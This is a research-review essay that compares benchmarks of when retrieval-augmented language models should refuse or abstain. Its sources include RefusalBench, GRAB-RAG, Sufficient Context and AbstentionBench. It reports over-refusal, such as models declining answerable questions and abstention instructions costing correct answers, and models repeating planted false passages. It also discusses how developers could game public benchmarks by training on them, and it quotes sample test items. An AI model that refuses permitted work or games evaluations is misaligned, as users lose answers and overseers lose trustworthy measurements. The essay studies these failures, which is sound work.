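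Memorisation cannot explain the RefusalBench results, because the researchers tested the models before releasing the items, so none of the models could have trained on them. For the same reason, the results do not show how well generation protects a test over the years. Once published, the 1,600 and the 1,506 items are as fixed as those in SQuAD 2.0, and a developer can train on them in the same way. The protection comes from generating new items, and the paper reports only one round of generation.

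Natural Questions, the source of the original questions, has been public since 2019, so models have quite possibly seen its questions and answers in training. This helps them on items with a mild flaw, where the original answer is still correct, but it could make them look worse at refusing than they would be with unfamiliar documents.

LIT-RAGBench avoids that problem by using invented companies. However, Itai and colleagues have published the questions, so later models could still be trained on them.

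### Labels that a careful reader would dispute

A score is only as reliable as the labels marking which items call for refusal. The catalogue of levers gives an example and an expected response for each lever, and some of these responses are doubtful or wrong. Although the examples are not test items, three language models and a human expert approved them, so the errors are evidence of how much the checking misses.

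| Context | Question | Expected response | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away." | What did the dog do? | Refuse: ambiguity | The sentence has one valid reading, and the dog ran away |
| "The old man the boats." | Who manned the boats? | Refuse: ambiguity | "Man" has to be the verb, so the answer is "the old" |
| Alice hired Bob, and a later entry states that Bob hired Alice | Who did Alice hire? | Refuse: contradiction | Both can be true |
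| Either John or Sarah left early, but the log does not specify which | Who left the meeting early? | Refuse: ambiguity | The text is clear, and the name is missing |
| A Mars rover found traces of water with its drill | What did its new lidar sensor find? | Answer: "traces of water" | The context reports no finding by a lidar |

The sentence about the dog is hard to read because of centre-embedding, where each clause sits inside another. It isn't ambiguous, though: the rat bit the cat, the cat chased the dog, and the dog ran away. A test of selective refusal should reward a model that works this out and answers correctly, but here that model is marked as having missed a refusal, while a model that gives up gets full credit.

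The lidar example is wrong in the other direction. A careful model would decline or point out that the finding came from the drill, and the marking would probably count that as a false refusal. The example seems intended to include a harmless false assumption, but the question is about the very thing that the context does not mention.

Bad labels probably had little effect on the published results. The levers behind the first two examples belong to high-intensity ambiguity, and the version that Muhamed and colleagues scored seems to have contained only four items of that kind. The published single-passage set has 71, but the three models with a published breakdown at that intensity all have rates in exact quarters, such as 50%, which is impossible with 71 items. Four items would also fit the total of 104 ambiguity items inferred earlier.

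Bad levers are a bigger concern for anyone who uses the published set. If the levers at that intensity contributed equally, two bad ones out of about ten would account for 14 of the 71 items, or 1.3% of all single-passage items that call for refusal. The lidar lever matters more with ten passages, where mild false premises make up 177 of the 450 answerable items. If one of ten levers in that group were bad, about 4% of the answerable items would be mislabeled.

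Errors in the original questions spread in a similar way. In the East India Company item, for example, the answer key treats a foothold as control. The researchers' filter compared the models' answers with the key, so it cannot catch a mistake that appears in both. If a model objected to a question, the filter would remove the question and the objection with it. One bad key can affect about 16 items, or 1% of the single-passage set.

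The human audit is the main safeguard for the labels, but it offers little protection against errors like those in the table. An expert who sees the lever and the expected response is likely to check whether the item follows the lever, and an item can do so fully even when the lever is bad.

The marking in fixed sets is also questionable. In LIT-RAGBench, one question required a data capacity in gigabytes, and models that answered "500 MB" instead of "0.5 GB" lost the point. But removing every relevant document is a more dependable way to make a question unanswerable than asking a language model to write a subtle ambiguity, though it produces only one kind of flaw, and an easy version of it.

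### Models as authors, judges and test subjects

The four models that wrote and checked RefusalBench's items are also among the nine frontier models it evaluates. Claude-4-Sonnet also judged the single-passage responses, including its own. Claude-4-Opus, another of the nine, helped write the examples in the catalogue.

This could favour Claude-4-Sonnet on single passages, where it had the highest refusal accuracy. It was the strictest checker and vetoed many items whose labels it judged wrong, so the remaining items match its own refusal judgments. Muhamed and colleagues could have tested for an advantage by scoring each model without the items it wrote, but they report no such scores.

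Some of their results are evidence against a large effect. Claude-4-Sonnet filtered the ten-passage set even more heavily, yet it answered nearly half of the items in that set that it should have refused. As a judge, it scored o4-mini's answers to single-passage questions much higher than its own. Judging refusals also leaves little room for favouritism, since the judge mostly has to recognise a code.

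A fixed test set can have the same conflict of interest. GPT-5 helped write LIT-RAGBench, translated it, and scored highest overall. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers, including its own.

Unanimous checking also limits how hard a generated test can get. An item is kept only if all four models can identify the flaw when given the intended label. This excludes flaws that those 2025 models could not recognise even with the label, which are the ones that would best separate stronger models. Fixed tests get too easy over time, and so would new items made with the same levers and checkers. The abstention part of LIT-RAGBench is already close to being too easy, since Claude Sonnet 4 got 57 of 60 items right in Japanese and 58 in English.

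### Training on the levers

Because the complete catalogue of levers is public, a developer who wants a high score can generate thousands of items similar to those in the test and train a model on them, without access to the test itself. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that such training is fundamentally different from memorising fixed items, because the model still has to apply what it has learned to new questions and documents. They nevertheless advise using the method for diagnosis.

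The reply is right about memorisation, but generated items can keep more traces of how they were altered than it acknowledges. One example from the catalogue asks whether a car is expensive. The context gives the price, then adds that "no explicit benchmark for what is considered expensive is provided". Hardly any real document would contain such a sentence. Another example lists the speed limits in two cities and adds that no nationwide limit is defined. A model could learn to refuse when it sees remarks like these, without learning to notice when a benchmark or a national rule is absent.

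Muhamed and colleagues criticise fixed sets for this kind of accidental pattern. Generating more items does not remove it, because every new item from the lever may contain it too. The problem could even be worse than in a set such as SQuAD 2.0, where many people with different habits wrote the questions.

Keeping some levers secret would be a partial remedy. If a model scored much higher on items from public levers than on items from secret ones with the same kind of flaw and the same intensity, it would probably have learned to recognize the public levers rather than learned the general skill of selective refusal. Testers could also show a model the contexts without the questions. If it could still predict which items call for refusal, the contexts alone would be enough to infer the label.

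Training a model on generated flaws is legitimate, and it is useful if the model learns from them to handle conflicting figures in real reports. After that training, however, tests made with the same levers can no longer measure whether the model has learned to do this.

### Diagnosis, realism, repeatability and cost

Generated tests are clearly better for diagnosis. RefusalBench can show that a model resolves small differences between numbers but fails to detect when two sources give different dates, and it has enough items of each kind that the result does not rest on a few examples. A fixed set could offer the same detail if someone wrote that many items by hand. LIT-RAGBench pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable counterpart, which makes it easier to interpret than a set of unrelated questions, but it cannot reliably distinguish one kind of flaw from another.

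Neither kind of test set is generally more realistic. Muhamed and colleagues defend planted flaws as a deliberate choice of precision over realism. That choice is reasonable for finding out what a model gets wrong, but the results don't show how often a particular company's assistant will fail. Results from LIT-RAGBench, which uses invented businesses, don't show this either. A procedure like UAEval4RAG at least uses the company's own documents, although the questions are still synthetic.

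Fixed sets make it easier to compare results over time. If two laboratories test different models on the same items, they can compare the scores directly and look up the items on which the models disagree. When each round uses a new set, a higher score may just mean that the items were easier. If refusal accuracy is near 50%, chance alone produces differences of up to about four percentage points between two new sets the size of the single-passage one, even if all the items are independent.

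Running the older models again on the new items deals with this, but only while those models are available, and companies withdraw them. Companies also withdraw the models that write and check the items. Muhamed and colleagues concede that exact replication is difficult with commercial models. A successor to GPT-4o might write harder flaws or reject more of them, so next year's test could differ in difficulty even with the same name and levers.

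The cost advantage of generated test sets is smaller than it first appears. The full RefusalBench evaluation took only a week and less than $10,000 of computing, but that figure excludes the work of the experts who wrote the levers and checked the samples. A tester can reuse the levers for free, but the human check applies only to the items from that round. New source documents or new generators require another check, which at 180 items per set covers more items than the whole of LIT-RAGBench contains.

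## Experiments that change only the documents

The same three models had very different results on LIT-RAGBench and RefusalBench, but the tests differ in their questions, prompts and marking as well as their documents. To isolate the effect of the documents, a researcher can use a paired design, asking a model the same question several times with different passages. If the model names a singer with one set of passages and declines to answer with another, the passages caused the change.

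### Missing answers and planted ones

Setiawan (2026) used this design in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* to build the GRAB-RAG benchmark. It contains 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia passages. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions.

| Version | The five passages | Correct response |
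|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Only passages that support the answer, repeated to fill all five places | Answer |
| Degraded | Three places for those passages, two for unhelpful ones | Answer |
| Missing | Five unhelpful passages | Abstain |
| Misleading | One passage edited to support a wrong answer, four unhelpful ones | Abstain |

The unhelpful passages are ones the retriever ranked highly but that don't contain the answer. To make a misleading passage, a program finds the answer in a good one and replaces it with something of the same type. For the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?", it replaces "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" in a passage about the singer's birth in New Orleans. If the answer is a year, the program shifts it by 10, 20 or 30 years. A clean replacement was possible for 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items.

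Setiawan tested three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, prompting them to answer using only the context and to abstain if it lacked enough information. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered. The first two columns of results cover all 500 questions in a collection, and the last two cover only those with a misleading version.

| Model | Questions | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
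|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Natural Questions | 56.2% | 59.0% | 1.0% | 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 89.4% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 89.2% | 90.6% | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 90.8% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 87.0% | 84.6% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

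When the answer was missing from the documents, the models answered at most 3% of questions, according to Setiawan, and at most 1% of those in the table. When one fluent passage supported a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the same questions. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or date, and only 3% gave the true one. The share that came from the planted text is probably somewhat higher, because a reply with only part of the planted name, such as "Archer", would count as some other wrong answer.

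The instruction to abstain reduced the average share of misleading items the models answered from 58.2% to 41.6%. It also reduced the share answered when the context was supportive, from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the answers lost were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made little further difference.

Setiawan checked 200 of the edits by hand and judged 26 of them broken, including one that describes a conflict "between the Republic of Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery". But excluding the broken edits raised the answer rate slightly, so they do not explain the result.

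The misleading contexts, though, add both a false answer and a passage about the right subject, so comparing them with the missing contexts cannot separate the two effects. Deleting the answer from the same passage would give a cleaner control. RefusalBench has items of roughly this kind, and its nine models answered more than half of them when given ten passages. Some of the increase in GRAB-RAG may therefore come from having relevant text, although the frequent repetition of planted answers suggests that the false answer matters more.

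The models declined to answer much more often on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that editing a passage there often disrupts the chain of facts and makes the passage look odd. A simpler explanation is that the models may have declined because a supporting passage was missing, not because of the falsehood. Each HotpotQA question has two supporting passages, but the misleading version includes only one edited passage and four unhelpful ones.

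### A model that does not use what it knows

Small models may follow a planted answer only because they don't know the true one. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is also in Setiawan's study, on questions about well-known subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. The model could answer most of these questions from memory. The study used only 37 distinct questions, repeated to give 147 runs per condition.

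| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0.0% | 100.0% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model always declined to answer, even though it could answer most of the questions without documents. With ordinary retrieved passages, it was slightly less accurate than without documents, mainly because the search sometimes failed to find relevant passages. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" when given retrieved passages.

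The comparison isn't exact because the prompts differed. Without documents, the model could use its own knowledge. In the other two conditions, the prompt required it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say so if the information was insufficient. It followed these instructions completely, which would count as perfect behaviour under RefusalBench.

Fasolino also damaged the retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not" or "never". The program could edit a passage only if it found something suitable to change, so Fasolino reports the results by the number of passages it actually edited.

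| Passages edited | Correct answers lost | False detail repeated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Fasolino calls the first of these percentages the "fooled rate", but it counts refusals as failures. With three edited passages, the model repeated a false detail in 15.2% of runs and abstained in 62.9%. Much of that 72% is good behaviour by the standard of selective refusal. However, 57.6% of the replies that repeated a false detail also contained a phrase such as "not enough information", so a reader could still believe the false detail.

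The rise in abstention is hard to interpret because the rows contain different mixes of questions. The model abstained in 31.3% of the runs where the program found nothing to edit, compared with 12.2% for retrieved passages in general, even though the passages were intact in both cases. Passages with nothing to edit may have been less informative.

Llama-3.1-8B repeated the planted answer in about half of Setiawan's misleading Natural Questions items (68% of the 74.3% it answered), at least twice as often as in Fasolino's runs. It could answer more of Fasolino's questions without documents, and the edits there were cruder; one placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". When Fasolino's program edited only one or two passages, the others could still contain the correct answer. Any of these differences could have made the model less likely to repeat the planted answer, and the two experiments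 cannot separate their effects.

### Sufficient context

The prompts in both experiments tell the model to abstain when it has too little information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines how much is enough. A question has sufficient context if some plausible answer to it exists given the information in the context. A plausible answer to a question about someone's birthplace has to be a place, but it doesn't have to be the true one, because the researchers wanted a label that a system could use when the correct answer isn't available.

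In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context says he lives in Paris. This context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory contexts are insufficient too, so the definition covers much of what RefusalBench calls flawed. But a passage that names Anne Archer as the singer counts as sufficient even though it is false.

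The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro label the same pairs. The prompt told it to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including those about hidden assumptions and arithmetic, answer each one, and then choose a label. With one worked example, it matched the human labels in 93% of cases. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched them in 81%, but this method requires an answer key.

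Joren and colleagues then used the labels to sort the responses of five models. The questions with sufficient context differ from those without, so the design is not paired, but all the models received the same items. The table uses the human labels, with 63 sufficient contexts and 52 insufficient ones.

| Model | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
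|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models abstained far more often when the context was insufficient, but they still answered 27% to 50% of the time, mostly wrongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers rose from 3.2% to 36.5%. The items were deliberately difficult, and many of the insufficient contexts contained closely related material. This is probably one reason the models did so much worse than Setiawan's small models when the answer was missing.

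Joren and colleagues also asked models the same questions with and without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with documents. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. They describe this as a loss of the ability to abstain when appropriate, and suggest that any context makes a model more confident.

These numbers are weak evidence for that, because they include questions whose documents were sufficient, and the model should decline those less often. They seem to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, on which Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when given no documents. About 77% of the FreshQA contexts were sufficient, so a model that relied entirely on its documents would decline roughly 23% of the questions, which is close to Gemini's 18.6%.

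### Deciding when to answer

Joren and colleagues advise against having a system refuse whenever a labelling model marks the context as insufficient, because the larger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the benchmark questions with insufficient context. Sometimes the model could answer without the documents. In other cases, it guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question or added one fact from its training to a partial chain of evidence. All of these answers would count as missed refusals under RefusalBench's scoring, but Joren and colleagues count them as successes.

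Their method combines the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. For open models, they get the confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model several times whether its answer is correct. For commercial models, where this would be expensive, they ask for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression turns the two signals into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs+wp)}}$$

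Here *s* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, *p* is the confidence, and *a*, *b* and *w* are weights fitted to earlier responses. The score is meant to estimate the chance that the answer is right, and the system answers only if the score is above a threshold that the developer chooses. With invented weights of −2, 1 and 3, an answer with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.80 if the context is sufficient and 0.60 if it isn't. The system would give this answer only with sufficient context if the threshold were 0.7, but in both cases if it were 0.5.

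Joren and colleagues compared this score with confidence alone at the same coverage, the share of questions the system answers. On HotpotQA, the label raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage, and by more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B in its most accurate range. On Musique, another set of questions that require several facts, the label did not improve accuracy for Gemma, which got only 18.4% of the questions right.

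The method can miss contradictions. The smaller labelling model, FLAMe, can read only a limited amount at once, so the researchers split the context into chunks and label the whole context "sufficient" if any chunk is. If one chunk gives revenue as $10 million and another gives $12 million, each is sufficient by itself, so the whole context would be labelled "sufficient" even though the definition makes it insufficient. A false but coherent passage also gets the label "sufficient", and in that case only low confidence could prevent an answer.

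### What a search brings in

Turning search on or off is another way to change the documents while keeping the question the same. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) did this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using 594 answerable questions and 594 that have no proper answer whatever the documents contain. Some of the unanswerable questions are about future events, some have a false premise, and some are too vague, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?"

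With search, the average accuracy of nine models on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of correct abstentions on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. In one case, Kimi-K2 without search explained that Atlantis has no coordinates. After one search, it gave those of a rock formation in Mauritania.

Most of the average fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from over 60% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search than without. Search therefore seems to harm abstention modestly in most of these models and severely in Hermes3-3B.

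Abstention varied much more with the content of the retrieved documents. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents into those that supported some answer and those that indicated the question had none, for example by stating that the information is unavailable. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents supported an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was none. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results for unanswerable questions, presumably because people rarely write about what nobody knows.

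However, the questions differ between these groups. A search about a future event is likely to find pages that call the outcome uncertain, while a search for the capital of Georgia finds pages about Tbilisi and Atlanta. Even without search, the nine models abstained on 65% of questions with unknown answers but on 28% of vague ones. Part of the gap could therefore come from the questions.

Xie and colleagues also added ten invented documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information is unavailable. Across the six models tested, correct abstentions rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The retriever may have ranked the new documents too low for them to reach the models. Placing the documents directly in the context would have been a better test of whether the models respond to them. Adding a sentence to the prompt warning that the question might be unanswerable raised abstentions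 further, to 60.2%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

### Looking for something shaped like an answer

One explanation is that a model looks in the context for the type of answer the question calls for, such as a name for a "who" question or a date for a "when" question, without checking whether the context is sufficient or true. It would then refuse when it finds nothing of that type and answer when it finds a planted name or speculative coordinates.

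Some details of Fasolino's experiment fit this well. The model repeated a false name or number in 15.2% of runs, but an inserted negation in only 1.1%. A passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid gives the model a false location to repeat, but one saying that Barack Obama "was never the 44th President" doesn't name anyone else. The real gap may be smaller, because Fasolino's program is poor at detecting repeated negations.

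*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a similar result from a multiple-choice test of eight recent models. Replacing the correct option with another wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. Every option still had the form of an answer. This is weaker support, though, because choosing among options is quite different from searching a passage.

The explanation is too simple if taken literally. Setiawan's unhelpful passages ranked high in the search results, so they must have contained plenty of names and dates on related subjects, yet the models almost never offered one as an answer. They evidently needed a passage to connect the name or date to the question. When given a single passage, the models in RefusalBench also refused most items with two conflicting facts or with evidence at the wrong level of detail, which is better than the explanation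 predicts.

The broken edits in GRAB-RAG also count against this explanation. If the 200 edits that Setiawan checked are typical, the published averages imply that the models answered roughly a quarter of the items with a broken edit and a third of the rest. The difference should have been larger if models answer only when the documents contain the right kind of answer, since a brewery is the wrong kind of answer when the question asks for a country at war. However, some of the broken edits were only implausible dates, which are still the right kind of answer, and 26 cases are too few to rely on.

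It is more accurate to say that a model checks whether some passage asserts an answer to the question, and often stops there. It would then notice a conflict within one short passage but miss a second revenue figure several passages away. This fits the RefusalBench results, where models answered far more items of both these kinds with ten passages than with one, although the two sets differed in more than their documents. A direct test would keep one relevant passage and vary only what replaces the answer: nothing, a wrong name or a word of the wrong type.

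### What could justify rejecting a false passage

GRAB-RAG shows that the models do not check for truth, but it isn't clear that they were supposed to. Under the prompt, the models must use only the context and abstain if the information is insufficient. A passage that names Anne Archer as the singer is sufficient, so a model that follows the prompt exactly should answer "Anne Archer". GRAB-RAG marks this as a failure, and it would also mark "Tami Lynn" as a failure. The range of 13.6% to 74.3% is a fair measure of how often a false passage would reach a user as an answer, but a misleading measure of how well the models follow their instructions. The answers alone also can't show whether a model internally registered that something was wrong.

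To reject the edited passage, a model would need some evidence that it was false. Sometimes the edit left a clue. In one item, the program replaced the football coach Don Shula with "Linda Warren", but a later sentence still began with "Shula retired". The other passages could not help, because Setiawan had chosen ones that did not contain the answer. The only other source was the model's memory, and without documents the three models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly.

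Setiawan tested how much the model's memory could help by asking it each question again without documents. One method abstains if a high-confidence answer from memory differs from the answer based on the documents. Another compares each passage with the answer from memory, using a separate model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another.

| Method | Misleading contexts answered | Supportive contexts answered | Correct answers lost on supportive contexts |
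|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain only | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (the baseline) |
| Compare the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Compare the passages with memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Both methods cut the number of misleading answers by about two thirds but also lost a large share of correct ones, because the remembered answer that overruled the passage was often wrong. To confirm this, Setiawan gave the contradiction check the true answer instead of the remembered one, for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The loss of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading contexts answered stayed at about 7%. No real system has the true answer, but the test shows that the check works reasonably well on supportive contexts when its reference answer is reliable. On degraded contexts, it still lost 58.3% of the correct answers, perhaps because it treated passages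 as contradictions when they covered related subjects but lacked the answer.

Different instructions might also change the result. None of Setiawan's prompts invited the model to question whether a passage was true. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that wording alone can greatly change how often a model abstains. When the evidence neither supported nor refuted a claim, a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points, while a user's insistence on the claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41.3 points. Some of that rise may reflect the request to confirm the claim, since a model that cannot confirm it may reply that it cannot answer. Even so, a document's effect in a paired experiment may well depend on the prompt that the researcher held constant.

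More sources would give a model better grounds for refusing. Setiawan cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. If one page names Anne Archer and two others name Tami Lynn, a model can detect the conflict without outside knowledge. But when the false page is the only one on the subject, as in GRAB-RAG, a stricter instruction to abstain will mostly make the model reject true passages along with false ones.

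## Whether larger models or longer reasoning help

Muhamed and colleagues write in their abstract that neither scale nor extended reasoning improves performance, but their results on size are more mixed, and they varied the amount of reasoning in only one model. Both might be expected to improve refusal, because a larger model knows more and a model that reasons before it replies has more chance to compare passages.

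### Size on single passages

To study the effect of model size, Muhamed and colleagues tested three families of open models on the single-passage set. The models in each family come from the same developer and differ mainly in their number of parameters.

| Family | Parameters | Answer accuracy | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | Rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between 4 and 7 billion | Below 17% at every size |
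| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | Peaked at 52.4% at 7 billion, then fell | Rose steadily from 5.1% to 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | Slightly lower at 70 billion | 3.1 times as high at 70 billion |

Refusal accuracy improved with size in two of the three families, but the scores were low. On the published set, a program that refused every question and always gave missing information as the reason would score about 17%. Qwen scored below that at every size, and the largest OLMo model was barely above it.

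OLMo gained about 2.8 percentage points each time its size doubled. At that rate, it would need 19 more doublings to reach Claude-4-Sonnet's 73.0%, making it roughly half a million times larger. This extrapolation is not a literal prediction, but it suggests that something other than size accounts for most of the gap.

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that answering and refusing "scale independently". The two scores don't rise together. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model answered almost as many answerable items correctly as Claude-4-Sonnet (56.1% against 57.7%), but its refusal accuracy was less than a quarter of Claude's. However, a model can produce this pattern just by rarely refusing.

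A greater willingness to refuse could also explain part of the Llama result. The larger model refused more flawed items for the right reason but answered slightly fewer answerable items correctly, and greater willingness to refuse would produce both changes. OLMo's scores changed in the same way above 7 billion parameters. Between 1 and 7 billion, however, both of its scores rose, which greater willingness to refuse could not have caused alone. The false and missed refusal rates at each size would show how much of each gain came from better distinguishing flawed items from answerable ones.

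### Larger commercial models

Companies rarely publish the size of their commercial models, but Claude-4-Opus is probably larger than Claude-4-Sonnet, and Nova-Premier larger than Nova-Pro, since their developers sell them as the more capable versions. The table compares each pair on RefusalBench. "Gap" is the refusal rate on flawed items minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Single passage: refusal accuracy | Single passage: gap | Ten passages: refusal accuracy | Ten passages: gap |
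|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Opus | 67.5% | 56.0 | 45.9% | 22.2 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.0% | 56.9 | 36.1% | 26.6 |
| Nova-Premier | 47.9% | 55.0 | 27.9% | 25.6 |
| Nova-Pro | 57.8% | 57.1 | 35.5% | 10.4 |

The only large difference in the gap is between the two Nova models on ten passages, where Nova-Premier was much better at telling flawed items from answerable ones. Its refusal accuracy was lower because Nova-Pro refused almost everything, so judging the effect of size by refusal accuracy alone would lead to the wrong conclusion for this pair. The larger Claude model had no advantage in the gap over the smaller one on either set.

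Other tests also show no consistent benefit from larger models. In the experiment by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered half of the questions that had insufficient context, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 27%. On LIT-RAGBench, GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4.1 mini at separating answerable from unanswerable questions in Japanese and slightly worse in English. These comparisons involve only 52 and 60 unanswerable items, so they could miss a moderate effect.

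### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) allows a better comparison because it is much larger. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Sixteen of the datasets come from earlier work on general subjects. The other four contain mathematics and science problems, and the researchers made most of these unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

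Only three of the datasets closely resemble RAG. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage, MuSiQue supplies passages for questions that require several facts, and QASPER has questions about the full text of computer science papers. Several others include a short description, such as a patient's symptoms or the properties of an animal species. Most of the rest contain only a question, for example about an unsolved problem or a future event. Averages over all 20 datasets therefore reflect abstention in general more than abstention when documents are flawed.

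Kirichenko and colleagues also use more generous scoring than RefusalBench. They count a reply as an abstention if it expresses real uncertainty, corrects a false premise, asks for clarification or answers each reading of an ambiguous question. A reply that gives two conflicting revenue figures could therefore earn credit. Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, which equals 100% minus the missed refusal rate.

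Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that model size has almost no effect on abstention. Their main evidence comes from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. They also tested Tülu 3, which starts from the same base models but was trained differently afterwards. Its developers released a copy after each stage of that training.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
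|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 49% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66% | 64% | 68% |
| Tülu 3, trained on example replies | 43% | 57% | not tested |
| Tülu 3, then on preferences between replies | 53% | 67% | not tested |
| Tülu 3, then on rewards for checkable answers | 51% | 66% | not tested |

Llama Instruct's score barely changed across a 50-fold increase in size, while every version of Tülu gained 14 or 15 percentage points between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The effect of size evidently depends on post-training. Meta's post-training may have already taught the 8-billion-parameter model most of what it could learn about when to abstain, while Tülu's may have worked well only on the larger model.

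Tülu's scores may be somewhat inflated because its training data includes examples from the same source as one of the 20 test sets. Both model sizes were trained on these examples, but the larger model could have learned more from them.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps before its reply. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was made from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair share an architecture and original training, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing unrelated models.

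| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | No | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Yes | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | No | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 | Yes | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | No | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | Yes | 80% | 66% |

Both reasoning models answered more questions correctly than the ordinary models but abstained much less. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop in abstention of 24%, which matches the mean of the two drops, 20 and 28 percentage points. As a share of the ordinary models' abstention rates, the drop is about 30% for the first pair and 39% for the second.

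Some of this drop may come from the procedure. After the model's reasoning, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer" to make it reply. A model continuing from those words may well answer even if it would otherwise have explained that the question lacks information. Testing the ordinary models with the same words added would show how much the words matter.

OpenAI's o1 abstained almost as often as GPT-4o. OpenAI has not said exactly how o1 was made, so the two models may differ in more than reasoning, but the result suggests that reasoning does not have to reduce abstention by 20 points or more.

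The marking is less likely to explain the drop. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, decided which replies were abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The researchers also told it whether each question called for abstention, which could have biased it towards the correct label. That would inflate the scores, but it would affect both members of a pair.

### Giving a model more time to think

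Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long one model, s1.1, reasoned. They stopped its reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and made it give its final answer. With more reasoning, accuracy rose on mathematics and science questions, but abstention did not improve on one set of arithmetic problems and became worse on another.

Reasoning was forced to end in the same way at every length, so the forced ending can't explain why abstention got worse with longer reasoning. But a model stopped after 512 tokens may not have finished its calculation, and could express doubt for that reason alone. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend as s1.1, while the results for o1 were mixed.

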